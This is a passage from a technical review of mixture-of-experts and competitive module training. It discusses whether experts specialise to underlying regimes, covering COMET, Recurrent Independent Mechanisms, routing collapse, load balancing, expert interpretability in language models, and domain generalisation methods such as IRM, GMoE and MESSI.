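In regression, the correct y shows which expert predicted best. Parascandolo and colleagues had no correct outputs to compare against. They left half of a training set of handwritten digits clean and transformed each image in the other half in one of ten ways: a shift by four pixels in one of eight directions, an inversion of contrast, or added noise. The two halves contained different images, so the data never included the original of a transformed digit.

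Each of the ten experts is a small network that turns one image into another. A further network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish clean digits from the experts' outputs and gives high scores to images that look clean. In each training round, every transformed image goes through all the experts, and the discriminator scores the ten outputs. Only the expert with the highest score then changes its parameters, in the direction that raises the score further. The discriminator trains at the same time, with the clean digits as positive examples and all the experts' outputs as negative ones. In symbols, the experts E_j maximise the average of

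max_j c(E_j(x′))

over the transformed images x′, where c is the discriminator's score. Before the competition begins, each expert learns to reproduce its input almost unchanged, so that all of them start from about the same level.

In 7 of 10 runs, each expert learned to undo exactly one transformation. In the other three runs, one expert undid two transformations and another undid none. An ordinary digit classifier recognised 40% of the transformed digits. After the highest-scoring expert had processed them, the classifier's accuracy rose to close to the 99% it achieved on clean digits.

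The experts also worked on new inputs. When Parascandolo and colleagues gave them letters from various alphabets, each expert applied the same transformation as it had to digits. Three experts working in sequence also recovered letters that had undergone three transformations, although no training image had undergone more than one. The researchers picked those three experts themselves, so this was a test with oracle routing. The result supports the claim that the experts can be recombined, but it doesn't show that the system could have found the right combination.

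A single network trained in the same way learned only to invert the contrast, even when it had about twice as many parameters as the ten experts combined. The researchers don't rule out that careful tuning would have improved it.

### How competition separates regimes, and how it fails

Updating only the winner separates regimes because training on one transformation does not help with another. An expert that happens to be slightly better at removing noise wins some noisy digits, improves by training on them, and then wins more. It gets no better at undoing shifts, so other experts can win the shifted digits. Similar transformations take longer to separate. In one run, the same expert handled both left and down-left shifts until about round 750, when another expert took over one of them.

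*Learnability and Competition in High-Dimensional Multi-Component ICA* (2026) describes a similar process in independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals. When each estimate clearly overlaps with one component at the start, it converges to that component. In a case where the initial overlap was less clear, one estimate aligned with two components before converging to one of them, and the other estimate converged to the remaining component.

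The same feedback can preserve a bad split. When Parascandolo and colleagues started the experts from random parameters instead of near the identity, only one run in ten was arguably good, and even in that run one expert handled two transformations and another handled none. Training five times as long did not help. By chance, one expert could win images from many transformations early on, which made it hard for the others to catch up.

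The four points from the regression example show why. Suppose expert A starts with a slope of 0.5 and expert B with a slope of 10. A is closer to every point, so it is assigned all four. Refitting A to them gives 0.5 again, and B has no points to learn from, so the split is permanent even though B could have learned one of the rules.

EM recovers from this start. B's largest weight is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, for the point (1, 2), but the refit divides by the sum of the weights, so B's slope jumps to 2. One round later the slopes are 1.98 and −0.84. Neural experts usually learn by small gradient steps instead of complete refits, and a weight that small would hardly move them, so competitive training of neural networks depends heavily on the experts starting on roughly equal terms.

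The number of experts also matters. With sixteen experts for the ten transformations, six never won an image and could be removed. With only six experts, several had to share transformations, and the classifier's accuracy on their outputs never exceeded 72%. Even with 64 clean images instead of 30,000, all the experts still specialised and the classifier reached 96% accuracy.

### COMET: mechanisms for moving objects

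Lei, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *Compete and Compose*, extended the competition to objects that move and interact. Their world model, COMET, contains several small networks called mechanisms. Each predicts how one object will move, given that object and one other, the context object. For M mechanisms and K objects, the model makes M × K predictions per object and trains only the mechanism behind the best one. The loss is

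Σ_i min_{m,j} d(z_i + Δz_i(m, j), z_i′),

where z_i is the current state of object i, z_i′ is its next state, Δz_i(m, j) is the change that mechanism m predicts with context object j, and d is the distance between prediction and outcome. The next moment in the recording supplies the correct answer, so COMET needs neither a discriminator nor clean reference data.

Here too, one or two mechanisms could win almost all the data. Lei and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up that trains every mechanism on all the data. They also choose the winner by its total error over 3 to 10 consecutive steps, depending on the dataset. Without this longer comparison, each mechanism learned a mixture of interactions.

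In a new environment, COMET keeps its mechanisms and learns only when to use them. It first replays a few recordings and identifies which mechanism and context object best predicted each object at each step. These choices become labels for a classifier, which learns to predict them from the current state alone and can then select a mechanism without seeing the outcome.

Lei and colleagues tested the model on three kinds of data:

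- **Particles.** Training used six environments with 2,000 recordings each. Five interactions, such as attraction and repulsion, occurred under different conditions.
- **Traffic.** In simulated scenes with two cars and a traffic light, the cars drove normally, drove slowly or ignored the light, depending on the environment. There were 2,000 recordings of each. In the test environment only one car drove slowly, so the other sometimes had to brake behind it.
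- **Team sports.** Training used 5,957 recordings of a simulated hockey game with four team line-ups, and the test used a fifth.

The particle test changes when each mechanism applies but keeps the mechanisms the same. In one training environment, particles of the same colour repelled each other, and all other pairs behaved as if a spring joined them. In the test environment, same-colour pairs behaved as if joined by a spring and all other pairs repelled each other. A model that has tied the forces to the colours must relearn both forces, whereas COMET only needs to learn when each one applies.

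One baseline, C-SWM, predicts the motion of all objects with a single network. The other, Neural Production Systems (NPS), has separate mechanisms, as COMET does, but trains them together with an attention-based selector. Although COMET was never given interaction labels, its mechanisms largely matched the true interactions, while those of NPS did not. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixture of environments. The same state can require different mechanisms in different environments, so a selector that receives only the state cannot always choose correctly. COMET avoids this problem during training by comparing predictions with what happened.

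To test the mechanisms apart from the classifier, the researchers ran COMET and NPS in unseen environments and picked the mechanism with the lowest error at each step. COMET's predictions were clearly better than those of NPS. With the classifier in place, COMET did better than both baselines on particles and traffic when there were few recordings from the new environment. With enough data, all the models did about equally well on these two tasks, so COMET's advantage was that it needed less data.

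In team sports, C-SWM did better than COMET. A player's best move can depend on everyone on the field, but COMET's mechanisms model interactions between only two objects at a time. COMET also had to be given the outlines of objects in images, or their exact states in the hockey game. It can't add a mechanism when a new environment contains an unfamiliar interaction.

### Selection by the input instead of the error

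In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019), modules compete on how relevant the input is to them, not on how well they predict. Each module has its own memory and parameters. At every time step, it compares a query computed from its memory with the current input and with an empty input. The modules that attend least to the empty input become active, up to a fixed number. Active modules update their memories and can read those of the other modules, while inactive modules keep theirs unchanged. Ordinary gradient descent trains the whole system at once.

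In a copying task, the model reads ten digits, waits through a series of blank steps and then reproduces the digits. After training with 50 blank steps, RIMs still copied perfectly with 200, while an LSTM, a common recurrent network, had a cross-entropy error of 3.56 and a transformer had 0.54. RIMs also predicted the motion of bouncing balls better than an LSTM when the number of balls differed from training.

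In another task, models classified handwritten digits pixel by pixel after being trained at 14 × 14 pixels and were tested at higher resolutions. At 19 × 19 pixels, a model with four of its six modules active was right 73.4% of the time, against 52.2% for an LSTM of the same size. Accuracy fell to 43.1% with five active modules and was 56.2% with all six. The advantage in this task therefore depended on the number of active modules, which the researchers set by hand, although the copying results hardly varied with it.

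We can learn more from these results about performance under new conditions than about whether the modules found the regimes. Goyal and colleagues show that different modules are active during the blank stretch of the copying task, but this is weaker evidence than COMET's match with the true interactions. Competition for input also explains only part of the gains, since removing it in Atari games made the model substantially worse but still better than an LSTM.

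### What each method must be given

None of these methods starts from the data alone.

| Method | What decides which expert learns | What someone must supply | How it selects an expert for new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching regression | Fit to the known answer | Number and form of the rules, starting values | Needs a separate router |
| MODE (Quiblier and colleagues) | Fit to the known velocity | Number of laws, the terms they may contain | Neural router, if the regime depends on position |
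| Competition for images (Parascandolo and colleagues) | Discriminator's score | Number of experts, clean reference images, start near the identity | Discriminator's score |
| COMET (Lei and colleagues) | Error on the next states | Number of mechanisms, time order, separate objects, length of the comparison | Classifier trained in the new environment |
| RIMs (Goyal and colleagues) | Attention to the input | Number of modules, number active at once, time order | The same attention |

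A regime often lasts for several steps, so time order can replace some of the other information. COMET uses this by comparing errors over a stretch of time. Switching dynamical systems use it by treating the regime as a hidden state that changes over time. *Unsupervised learning of multiscale switching dynamical system models from multimodal neural data* (2025) fits such models to brain recordings with EM. As in the four-point example, the refitting step splits into a separate problem for each regime.

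Some recent methods try to reduce what people must specify. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) creates competition through the training loss alone. The modules sorted the data into meaningful groups without reducing accuracy, but only a few layers of the network were modular. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes two other approaches. NEO uses the minimum description length principle, under which an extra mechanism is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the data by more than its own length. However, its mechanisms act on the whole scene, not on individual objects. In PoE-World, a language model writes small programs that together predict what happens next. The programs are easy to inspect and need little data, but they require symbolic inputs and have so far worked only in game-like settings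 with simple dynamics.

In other work, the designers choose the division in advance instead of finding regimes in the data. *BRICKS-WM* (2026) separates background dynamics from agent dynamics, freezes the background module and fits a new agent to it, so part of the world model can be reused.

Posner and colleagues, who all worked on COMET, regard current methods for discovering mechanisms as proofs of concept that are hard to scale. They also say the field lacks benchmarks with well-understood mechanisms, which researchers could use to check what a model has learned. It is still an open question how a system should decide when to add, merge or revise a mechanism.

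Selecting among experts may be easier than obtaining suitable ones. *A Context-aware Gated Convex Mixtures of LSTM Experts for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) trained experts on separate regimes and then froze them. A learned router tracked regime changes with much less error than a rule based on the experts' recent errors. Experts trained on a mixture of all the regimes tended to become generalists.

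## Do experts trained together come to match the regimes?

Most mixture-of-experts models are not trained competitively. Gradient descent adjusts the router and all the experts together to reduce the error of the combined output, so any specialisation is a by-product. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) generated their data from rules they had chosen, so they could check whether the experts specialised.

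### A test with known rules

Each example has an input x, a label c that identifies the rule, and an output y. For instance, if x is the pair (1, 2), the correct output is 3 when the label selects addition and 2 when it selects multiplication. In the simplest tasks, each rule is a different weighted sum of two random numbers, y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂. The tasks for attention layers use sequences, and the rule for each item determines which other items to look up and how to combine their contents. In the tasks for recurrent networks, the rule determines how a hidden state changes at each time step.

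Mittal and colleagues compared four models, all of which receive both x and c. The monolithic model is a single network. In the modular model, every expert returns an output and a confidence score, and the model weights the outputs by the normalised scores. A variant computes the weights from c alone, so x cannot interfere with the routing. The fourth model uses oracle routing in both training and testing, so each expert handles only one rule.

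The number of experts always equalled the number of rules, and the models had roughly the same number of parameters. The researchers tried five numbers of rules between 2 and 32, five model sizes, and both regression and classification. For each setting they drew five random sets of rules and trained every model from five random starts, for a total of about 20,000 models.

Given enough capacity, the monolithic model can represent everything the modular model can. The modular model can represent everything the label-routed model can, and the label-routed model can reproduce oracle routing exactly. So if oracle routing gives better results, it is probably because training did not find a solution that the other three models could express.

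### Measuring collapse and specialisation

Suppose a trained model has three experts and gives them these average weights on three equally common rules:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rule 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

One of the collapse measures looks at the least-used expert. If there are R rules and p(m) is the average weight of expert m, collapse is

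1 − R · min_m p(m).

For the table, this is 1 − 3 × 0.033 = 0.9. The value is 0 if all experts are used equally and 1 if at least one is unused. A companion measure counts the under-use of all the experts.

Alignment measures how far the table is from the closest perfect one-to-one assignment of rules to experts. For each possible assignment, it adds up the absolute differences between the actual weights and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the assigned expert and 0 for the others, and it keeps the smallest total. Here the best assignment matches each rule to the expert with the same number. The differences are 0.4 in the first row, 0.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third, for a total of 2.4. Mittal and colleagues normalise the total. One way to do this is to divide by 4, the largest value possible for a table of this size, which gives 0.6, where 0 would be perfect. With 32 rules there are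 about 2.6 × 10³⁵ assignments, but a standard algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

The two measures can give opposite results. If every weight in the table were one third, collapse would be 0 because all the experts would be used equally, but alignment would be at its worst because none would have its own rule.

A further score, called adaptation, measures how closely the use of the experts follows the rules when their proportions change. It adds up the differences between the experts' weights and the rules' shares of the data. If the three rules now make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the data, perfectly specialised experts would get 10%, 20% and 70% of the weight, for a score of 0. Experts with equal weights on every rule would still get a third each, for a score of 0.73.

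### What the 20,000 models showed

Oracle routing won most of the comparisons and learned faster. Its advantage was greatest with many rules. The ordinary modular model beat the monolithic model overall, but usually by a small margin. With only a few rules, the monolithic model did about as well and sometimes better.

The two models that had to learn their routing showed collapse and imperfect specialisation, and both problems grew with the number of rules. A simple calculation suggests why. If each rule were assigned at random to one of as many experts as there are rules, two rules would get separate experts half the time and four rules 9% of the time. For 32 rules the chance would be about 2 in 10 trillion, and on average 12 of the 32 experts would have no rule at all. Training does better than chance, but it still has to avoid putting two rules on the same expert.

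Routing by the label alone reduced collapse and improved specialisation slightly. The label is all the information the router needs, so interference from x can explain only part of the collapse and poor specialisation.

The OOD tests provide little evidence about compositional generalisation. Mittal and colleagues tested known rules on new inputs, either doubling the variance of the inputs or changing the length of the sequences, for example from 10 items in training to 30. They note that the results often closely followed the in-distribution results. They did not hold out any combinations of rules for testing. Their experiments therefore support specialisation as a way to fit many rules at once, but do not show whether specialised experts recombine better.

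The setting may also have been unfavourable to modular models. Every training step used fresh examples, so no model ran short of data, but much of the case for modules is that they need less data. The researchers also did not tune the models individually or test hard selection of experts.

### Why the training loss allows a poor split

The usual training loss depends only on the experts' combined output. Take two regimes with the rules y = 2x and y = −x, and a router that can tell them apart. Suppose one expert learns 3x and the other −2x, and the router weights them 0.8 and 0.2 in the first regime and 0.2 and 0.8 in the second. The output is then 2.4x − 0.4x = 2x in the first regime and 0.6x − 1.6x = −x in the second. The model makes no errors, although neither expert has learned either rule.

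This model would still work if the proportions changed, because its weights depend only on the regime. But it fails when an expert is used alone. With oracle routing, the first expert gives 3x where the answer is 2x. The loss that Jacobs and colleagues proposed in 1991 would penalise this pair, because it requires each expert to produce the whole answer.

However, that loss does not prevent one expert from handling several regimes. In the experiments of Mittal and colleagues, every expert receives the label c, so a large enough expert can learn all the rules. The model can then predict perfectly by putting all its weight on that expert or by weighting several copies of it equally.

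Gradient descent has no reason to tidy up afterwards. Let ŷ be the combined output. When the loss is the squared error, the training signal for the output f_m of expert m is proportional to

g_m · (y − ŷ),

and the signal for its router score is proportional to

g_m · (y − ŷ) · (f_m − ŷ).

Once the combined output is correct, y − ŷ and both signals are zero, even if the experts divide the work badly. Before then, the factor g_m gives a larger signal to experts that already have a high weight. For the same error, an expert with a weight of 0.9 gets 90 times the signal of one with a weight of 0.01. This produces the self-reinforcing imbalance that leads to collapse.

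### Modules that depend on their usual partners

In neural module networks, the designers decide in advance much of how the work is divided. These networks answer each question by connecting a few trainable modules. If the question is whether an A is left of a B, one module can find the A, another can find the B, and a third can compare their positions.

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested such networks on new combinations of objects. The networks answered yes-no questions about whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another in an image of five letters or digits. The 36 possible letters and digits give 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first-named object with only one other object, which left 144 questions for training and 4,896 for testing.

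When the researchers fixed the connections in a tree, with two modules that each receive one object's name and a third that combines their results, the network answered almost every new question correctly. When they connected the modules in a chain, the network did barely better than guessing, though it had little difficulty when training included all the pairs. Of two general-purpose networks for visual reasoning, MAC answered 86% of the new questions correctly and FiLM answered 65%.

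The researchers then let training choose between the tree and the chain by adjusting the probability of each. They tried this with two types of module, called Residual and Find. In the hardest version, the results were as follows:

| Module type | Probability of tree at the start | Probability after training | Errors on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
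| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

Models that started close to the chain layout stayed with it, even though only the tree generalised. The Residual model that started at 0.5 made few errors without settling on either layout. Its modules were right about 99% of the time when connected as a tree and about 60% as a chain, and the blend of the two usually gave the correct answer.

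Learning which words each module should read was also unreliable. With the tree fixed and one training partner per object, the model got 27% of new questions wrong on average. With two partners, nine runs out of ten were almost perfect, and with 18 partners all ten were. More partners help because, if A always comes with Q in training, a module that reads a mixture of the two words does as well as one that reads only A. A second partner makes the mixture less reliable. In the hardest version, accuracy was high when different modules focused on different object words. Jarvis and colleagues call the modules in the failed cases coupled, meaning that they do not specialise in a way that makes them useful as separate parts.

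A correct layout does not guarantee success either. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) builds on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes on which several models had reached 97% to 99% accuracy. Some CLEVR questions identify an object with a phrase like "the same size as the brown cube", and others compare two objects, but none use such a phrase inside a comparison. The researchers wrote seven sets of questions that combine familiar phrases in new ways like this.

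Module networks often did poorly on these questions even when the researchers supplied the correct program, which specifies the modules and their connections, so the problem was in the modules or in what they passed to one another. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected the latter, because their modules exchanged large three-dimensional arrays, which can carry many details that only modules trained together can use. A new design that passed short vectors did much better. It also gave every module direct access to the image and made the modules share their image filters, so the shorter vectors may not account for all of the improvement.

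### What load balancing can and cannot repair

Load balancing counters collapse, but equal use alone does not make experts specialise. Mittal and colleagues confirmed this with a random-routing baseline, which did not collapse but specialised poorly. They suggest load balancing as a remedy for their trained models but did not test it.

The penalty can also break up a good division, depending on which inputs it covers. Suppose four experts each handle one topic, and the router is trained with the *Switch Transformers* penalty. A batch with equal amounts of all four topics incurs the minimum penalty, α. A batch of only mathematics incurs 4α, and the router can reduce this only by spreading mathematics across the experts. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that small batches therefore encourage routers to send dissimilar inputs to the same expert, since most of the text in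 a document is on the same broad topic. The language model OLMoE was trained on batches of four million tokens, which contain many documents, so the argument is most convincing when the penalty is applied separately to small parts of a batch.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a mathematical version. Let P be the router's matrix, and let h_i be the hidden state of token i, the vector that represents the token inside the model. Suppose that the hidden states in a batch are

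h_i = μ + ξ_i,

where μ is what all the tokens have in common and ξ_i is what distinguishes token i. If Pμ favours one expert, it does so for every token, and the load becomes uneven. The penalty therefore pushes Pμ towards adding the same amount to every expert's score, which has no effect on the softmax. In other words, the router learns to ignore whatever the tokens share. In a batch about a single topic, that includes the topic.

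The proof uses a simplified penalty and assumes that the scores are small. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that it may explain a 2025 finding by Qiu and colleagues that balancing over small batches produced a model with the same pattern of expert use for every topic. Wang and colleagues also found that the router of gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing penalty, suppressed the shared direction in its deeper layers, while the router of Trinity-Mini-Base, which was trained without one, did not. The two models also used different optimisers, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

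### What experts in language models specialise in

Early studies disagree about what the experts in trained language models specialise in. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) says that studies of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 reported experts for broad domains such as biology or code, while studies of Mixtral and OpenMoE found that routing mostly followed syntax or individual tokens. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think Mixtral's experts show little specialisation because of sparse upcycling, which starts the experts as copies of part of an existing dense model.

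Specialisation by topic is not quite the same as specialisation by regime. A topic is a domain, such as law or medicine, and legal and medical texts share most of their grammar. An expert that closes brackets in every kind of text might match a regime very well but show no preference for any topic.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, measured how much different topics share experts. They ran three models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. For each domain and layer, they listed the experts with the highest average router weights, as many as the model runs per token. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of experts in both divided by the number in at least one. It averaged about 0.87 in all three models. For two lists of eight, seven shared experts give 7/9 = 0.78 and eight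 give 1, so a typical pair of domains shared nearly all its leading experts.

Wang, Xu and colleagues call this shared group a standing committee. Their examples suggest that its members handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less prominent experts handle specialised knowledge. However, the team recorded the router's weights at the last token by default. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way, so a router that responds to the format would choose the same experts whatever the subject.

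Other evidence makes this a serious concern. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that unrelated prompts could activate nearly the same experts in deep layers while a model was reading them, and that differences appeared once it started to write. They explain routing by the similarity of hidden states. Because the router is a linear map, the scores of two tokens satisfy

‖Ph_i − Ph_j‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h_i − h_j‖.

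Tokens with similar hidden states therefore get similar scores, and so may tokens whose hidden states differ only in directions that the router ignores. This pattern held in five models. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to many of the same experts in the first layer whether the text was about everyday life or programming, but the overlap fell in later layers, where context has more influence on routing.

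Herbst and colleagues tried to describe what each expert does. They measured an expert's contribution as the size of its output multiplied by its router weight, and collected the 20 passages where this peaked highest. One language model used these passages to write a one-sentence label, and another judged whether the label fitted each of 20 further passages, half of which had activated the expert. Most labels achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for accepting every passage.

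Some experts had a recognisable subject, such as patents and legal documents, but many others had a narrower task. One OLMoE expert completed chemical and biological word endings, and another closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are best described as specialists in fine-grained tasks. These tasks are closer to regimes than broad subjects are.

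They also tested 30 OLMoE experts on sentences written to suit their labels. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. This is weak evidence for the labels, because OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts for each token and would leave out an arbitrary expert 87.5% of the time. The matched sentences are better evidence that the labels are at least partly right. But a label based on an expert's highest peaks may miss much of what it usually does.

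Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked individual neurons inside the experts by the size of their contribution to the output, including the router's weight, on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Across six models, two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons (the highest-ranked 6.25%), compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains and about 6% expected from random selection.

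Using the same experts explains only part of the agreement between samples within a domain. When Zhou and colleagues kept the number of neurons from each expert fixed but picked the neurons at random, the overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points lower. Format also mattered. Within the same subject or language, multiple-choice and free-form samples shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, which adds to the doubts about measuring specialisation at the end of multiple-choice prompts.

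On average, 13% to 23% of experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons that were important for only one domain. The routers also sent those experts more of that domain's text, although the difference ranged from 4 percentage points in one model to 26 in another. An expert can therefore serve several domains and still specialise partly in one. Shared words accounted for some of the overlap between domains, but most of the difference between domains remained when the researchers compared only those words.

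Lasy and colleagues found an even finer mixture. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret. They grouped all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning and, for each expert, took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters on average in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for 20 random features.

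Lasy and colleagues expect an expert with one coherent domain to have a single cluster. This standard is demanding, since even a purely medical expert might need separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and surgery. But the numbers are closer to those for a random collection than to those for a single subject, which fits their view that each expert handles many unrelated features. Descriptions based on several features also predicted routing better than those based on tokens, scoring 0.49 compared with 0.30 on gpt-oss-20b.

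They suggest that unrelated features share an expert because they seldom occur together and so rarely interfere. If that is right, a text that combines two features for the first time could cause a problem, because the same expert may have to handle both at once after only handling them separately.

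## Do experts with separate invariances do better on unseen domains than one invariant model?

An expert trained in the ordinary way can learn patterns that hold only in the training domains. Researchers in domain generalisation, who train a model on several domains and test it on a new one, try to remove such patterns by requiring invariance. Most of their methods require a single invariance across all the training domains. A model with several experts could instead make each expert invariant only across the domains that share its rule.

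### What a single invariance requires

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which predicts the label from those features. If R_d is the average error in domain d, IRM minimises

Σ_d R_d(w ∘ Φ), on condition that w is the best classifier for Φ in every domain d.

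In practice, a penalty replaces the condition. It measures how steeply each domain's error changes when the classifier changes, and it is zero for a domain if the classifier already minimises that domain's error.

Suppose a digit's shape indicates the right label in 75% of images in each of two equally large training domains, while its colour does so in 90% of images in one domain and 80% in the other. Plain training, which minimises the average error over the training domains, relies on colour and is right 85% of the time. In a new domain where colour indicates the right label only 10% of the time, its accuracy falls to 10%. IRM does not use colour, because a prediction based on colour should be 90% certain in one training domain and 80% in the other, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. It uses shape, which is equally reliable in both, and its accuracy stays at 75%.

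The same test can discard useful features. The texture of an animal's fur might indicate the species in 90% of photographs and 80% of paintings. IRM rejects texture, as it rejects colour, even if texture would have been right in 85% of cartoons. The training figures for colour and texture are identical, so we can't tell from them whether an unstable feature will stay useful or reverse, and requiring invariance means assuming that it will do harm.

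Other methods match the distribution of features across domains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes the common aim as making P(Z | Y), the distribution of features Z among examples with label Y, the same in every domain. IRM's condition differs slightly because it concerns the label given the features, but both exclude the fur texture.

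### The DomainBed test

The standard test is DomainBed, a collection of image datasets that Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published in 2021. Researchers choose one domain as the target and train on all the others. They set aside 20% of each training domain for validation and keep the version of the model with the highest average accuracy on those images, so they use no target images for training or model selection. They repeat this with each domain as the target and average the results.

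Four of the datasets matter most here:

- **PACS** contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.
- **OfficeHome** contains art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs.
- **TerraIncognita** contains wildlife pictures from automatic cameras at four locations.
- **DomainNet** has six styles, including infographics and quick drawings.

The target domain contains familiar classes in an unfamiliar style or place. A known regime may apply to these new inputs, or an unseen regime may apply, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish the two cases. It also doesn't test new combinations of known parts, whereas experiments with combined image corruptions do.

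IRM has done poorly on this test. With ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, Nguyen and colleagues report average accuracies of 52.2% for IRM, 59.8% for plain training and 58.1% for CORAL, which matches the correlations between features across domains. For the same four datasets, the figures in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Are Domain Generalizable Learners* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2022) average 57.3% for IRM, 60.4% for plain training and 60.7% for CORAL. Plain training is therefore a harder baseline for experts to beat than a globally invariant model.

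### GMoE: experts without an invariance penalty

Li and colleagues provided the first strong result for sparse experts on DomainBed. They began by comparing single models. On several datasets, a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, did better with plain training than a ResNet-50 with more parameters did with specialised methods. They concluded that architecture might matter more than the choice of loss.

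To explain this, they measure how well a network's structure suits a rule. If the rule consists of n functions and the network has one module for each, the measure is n times the number of examples needed to learn the hardest function, and a lower value means a better fit. They prove that plain training generalises to the new domain if the training set is larger than this value for the stable rule. If the training set is instead larger than the value for a shortcut, the model learns the shortcut.

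The proof assumes that the training images cover every feature in the test images. It also assumes that the modules learn one after another from correct intermediate answers, which Li and colleagues themselves call impractical.

They argue that experts help because recognising an object involves conditional rules. Grey skin is enough to identify an elephant in ordinary photographs, but many elephants in DomainNet aren't grey and still have trunks and large ears. A model should therefore apply different filters to different parts, for example checking for a curve if a patch shows a tusk. A router and experts can implement such rules. In the theory, extra experts help as long as they divide the rules into easier tasks. Beyond that point, they only add modules to train.

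The resulting model, GMoE, replaces the feed-forward blocks in two of the transformer's later layers with experts. Its router compares the direction of each patch's vector with a learned direction for each expert. Li and colleagues chose this router because they expected an ordinary linear one to group patches by style, and so treat a clip-art elephant like other clip art. GMoE needs no domain labels and no invariance penalty.

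Compared with plain training of the same kind of transformer, GMoE raised accuracy from 86.2% to 88.1% on PACS, from 72.2% to 74.2% on OfficeHome and from 47.3% to 48.7% on DomainNet. The largest gain was on TerraIncognita, from 42.0% to 48.5%, but the transformer started low there. ResNet-50 reached 47.2% with plain training, and the best specialised method reached 50.4%.

In a harder test, Li and colleagues trained the models only on DomainNet's paintings and tested them on its other five styles. They report average relative improvements over ResNet-50 of 38.6% for the transformer and 42.3% for GMoE. Quick drawings inflate these averages because ResNet-50 classified only 2.2% of the drawings correctly. The average accuracies were 27.0% for ResNet-50, 31.4% for the transformer and 31.9% for GMoE, so the experts added only half a percentage point to the transformer's accuracy.

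Some evidence suggests that GMoE's experts handle object parts that recur across styles. On a dataset of birds in four styles, one expert mostly received patches of the head, another the breast and belly, and a third the back and tail. But Nguyen and colleagues found that on OfficeHome, the outputs of different GMoE experts had an average cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. About 54% of the experts received almost no weight. GMoE's accuracy therefore does not prove that its experts specialised.

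### The case for invariance within subsets

Nguyen and colleagues propose a model called MESSI, in which each expert is invariant only across the domains it serves. They start by describing global invariance as the maximisation of

I(Z; Y) − λ Σ_{i<j} I(Z; D | Y, D ∈ {i, j}).

The first term is the information that the features Z contain about the label Y. Each term in the sum is the information that the features contain about which of two domains an image came from, once its label is known. The constant λ sets the strength of these penalties. Each pair of domains adds one penalty, so three domains produce three penalties and 17 domains produce 136.

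The paper proves that the best achievable value of the training objective never rises as domains are added. If the features satisfy the invariance exactly, the information they carry about the label cannot rise either. This is largely because added domains bring extra penalties, which are never negative and so can't raise the total. The comparison also treats the objective's first term as unchanged, although new domains bring new data. The result doesn't cover accuracy on an unseen domain, which another training domain can improve by exposing a shortcut, even while lowering the objective.

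Their experiment with coloured digits shows both effects. The task was to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Domains differed in the rotation of the digits and in how often colour agreed with the label. In the test domain, the digits were upright and colour did not help predict the label. The number of training domains rose from 3 to 17 while the total number of training images stayed the same.

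Accuracy rose at first and then fell. With its weakest penalty, CORAL peaked at 72.0% and ended at 69.4%, and with its strongest it fell from 67.7% to 59.8%. MESSI peaked at 75.3% and ended at 73.5%. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so even a model that recognised every digit would score about 75%, which MESSI reached at its peak.

The larger drops under stronger penalties fit the claim that global alignment removes useful information. However, MESSI declined too, and the experiment included no model without alignment. Having fewer images per domain may have caused some of the decline.

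Smaller subsets of domains impose fewer constraints on each expert, but they also filter out fewer shortcuts. An expert that serves a single domain satisfies the invariance condition whatever it learns. In the earlier colour example, an expert for the first domain alone could rely on colour and fail when the colours reversed. The benefit of separate experts therefore depends on finding subsets that are large enough to expose shortcuts and whose domains are similar enough to share useful features.

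### What the optimality theorem proves

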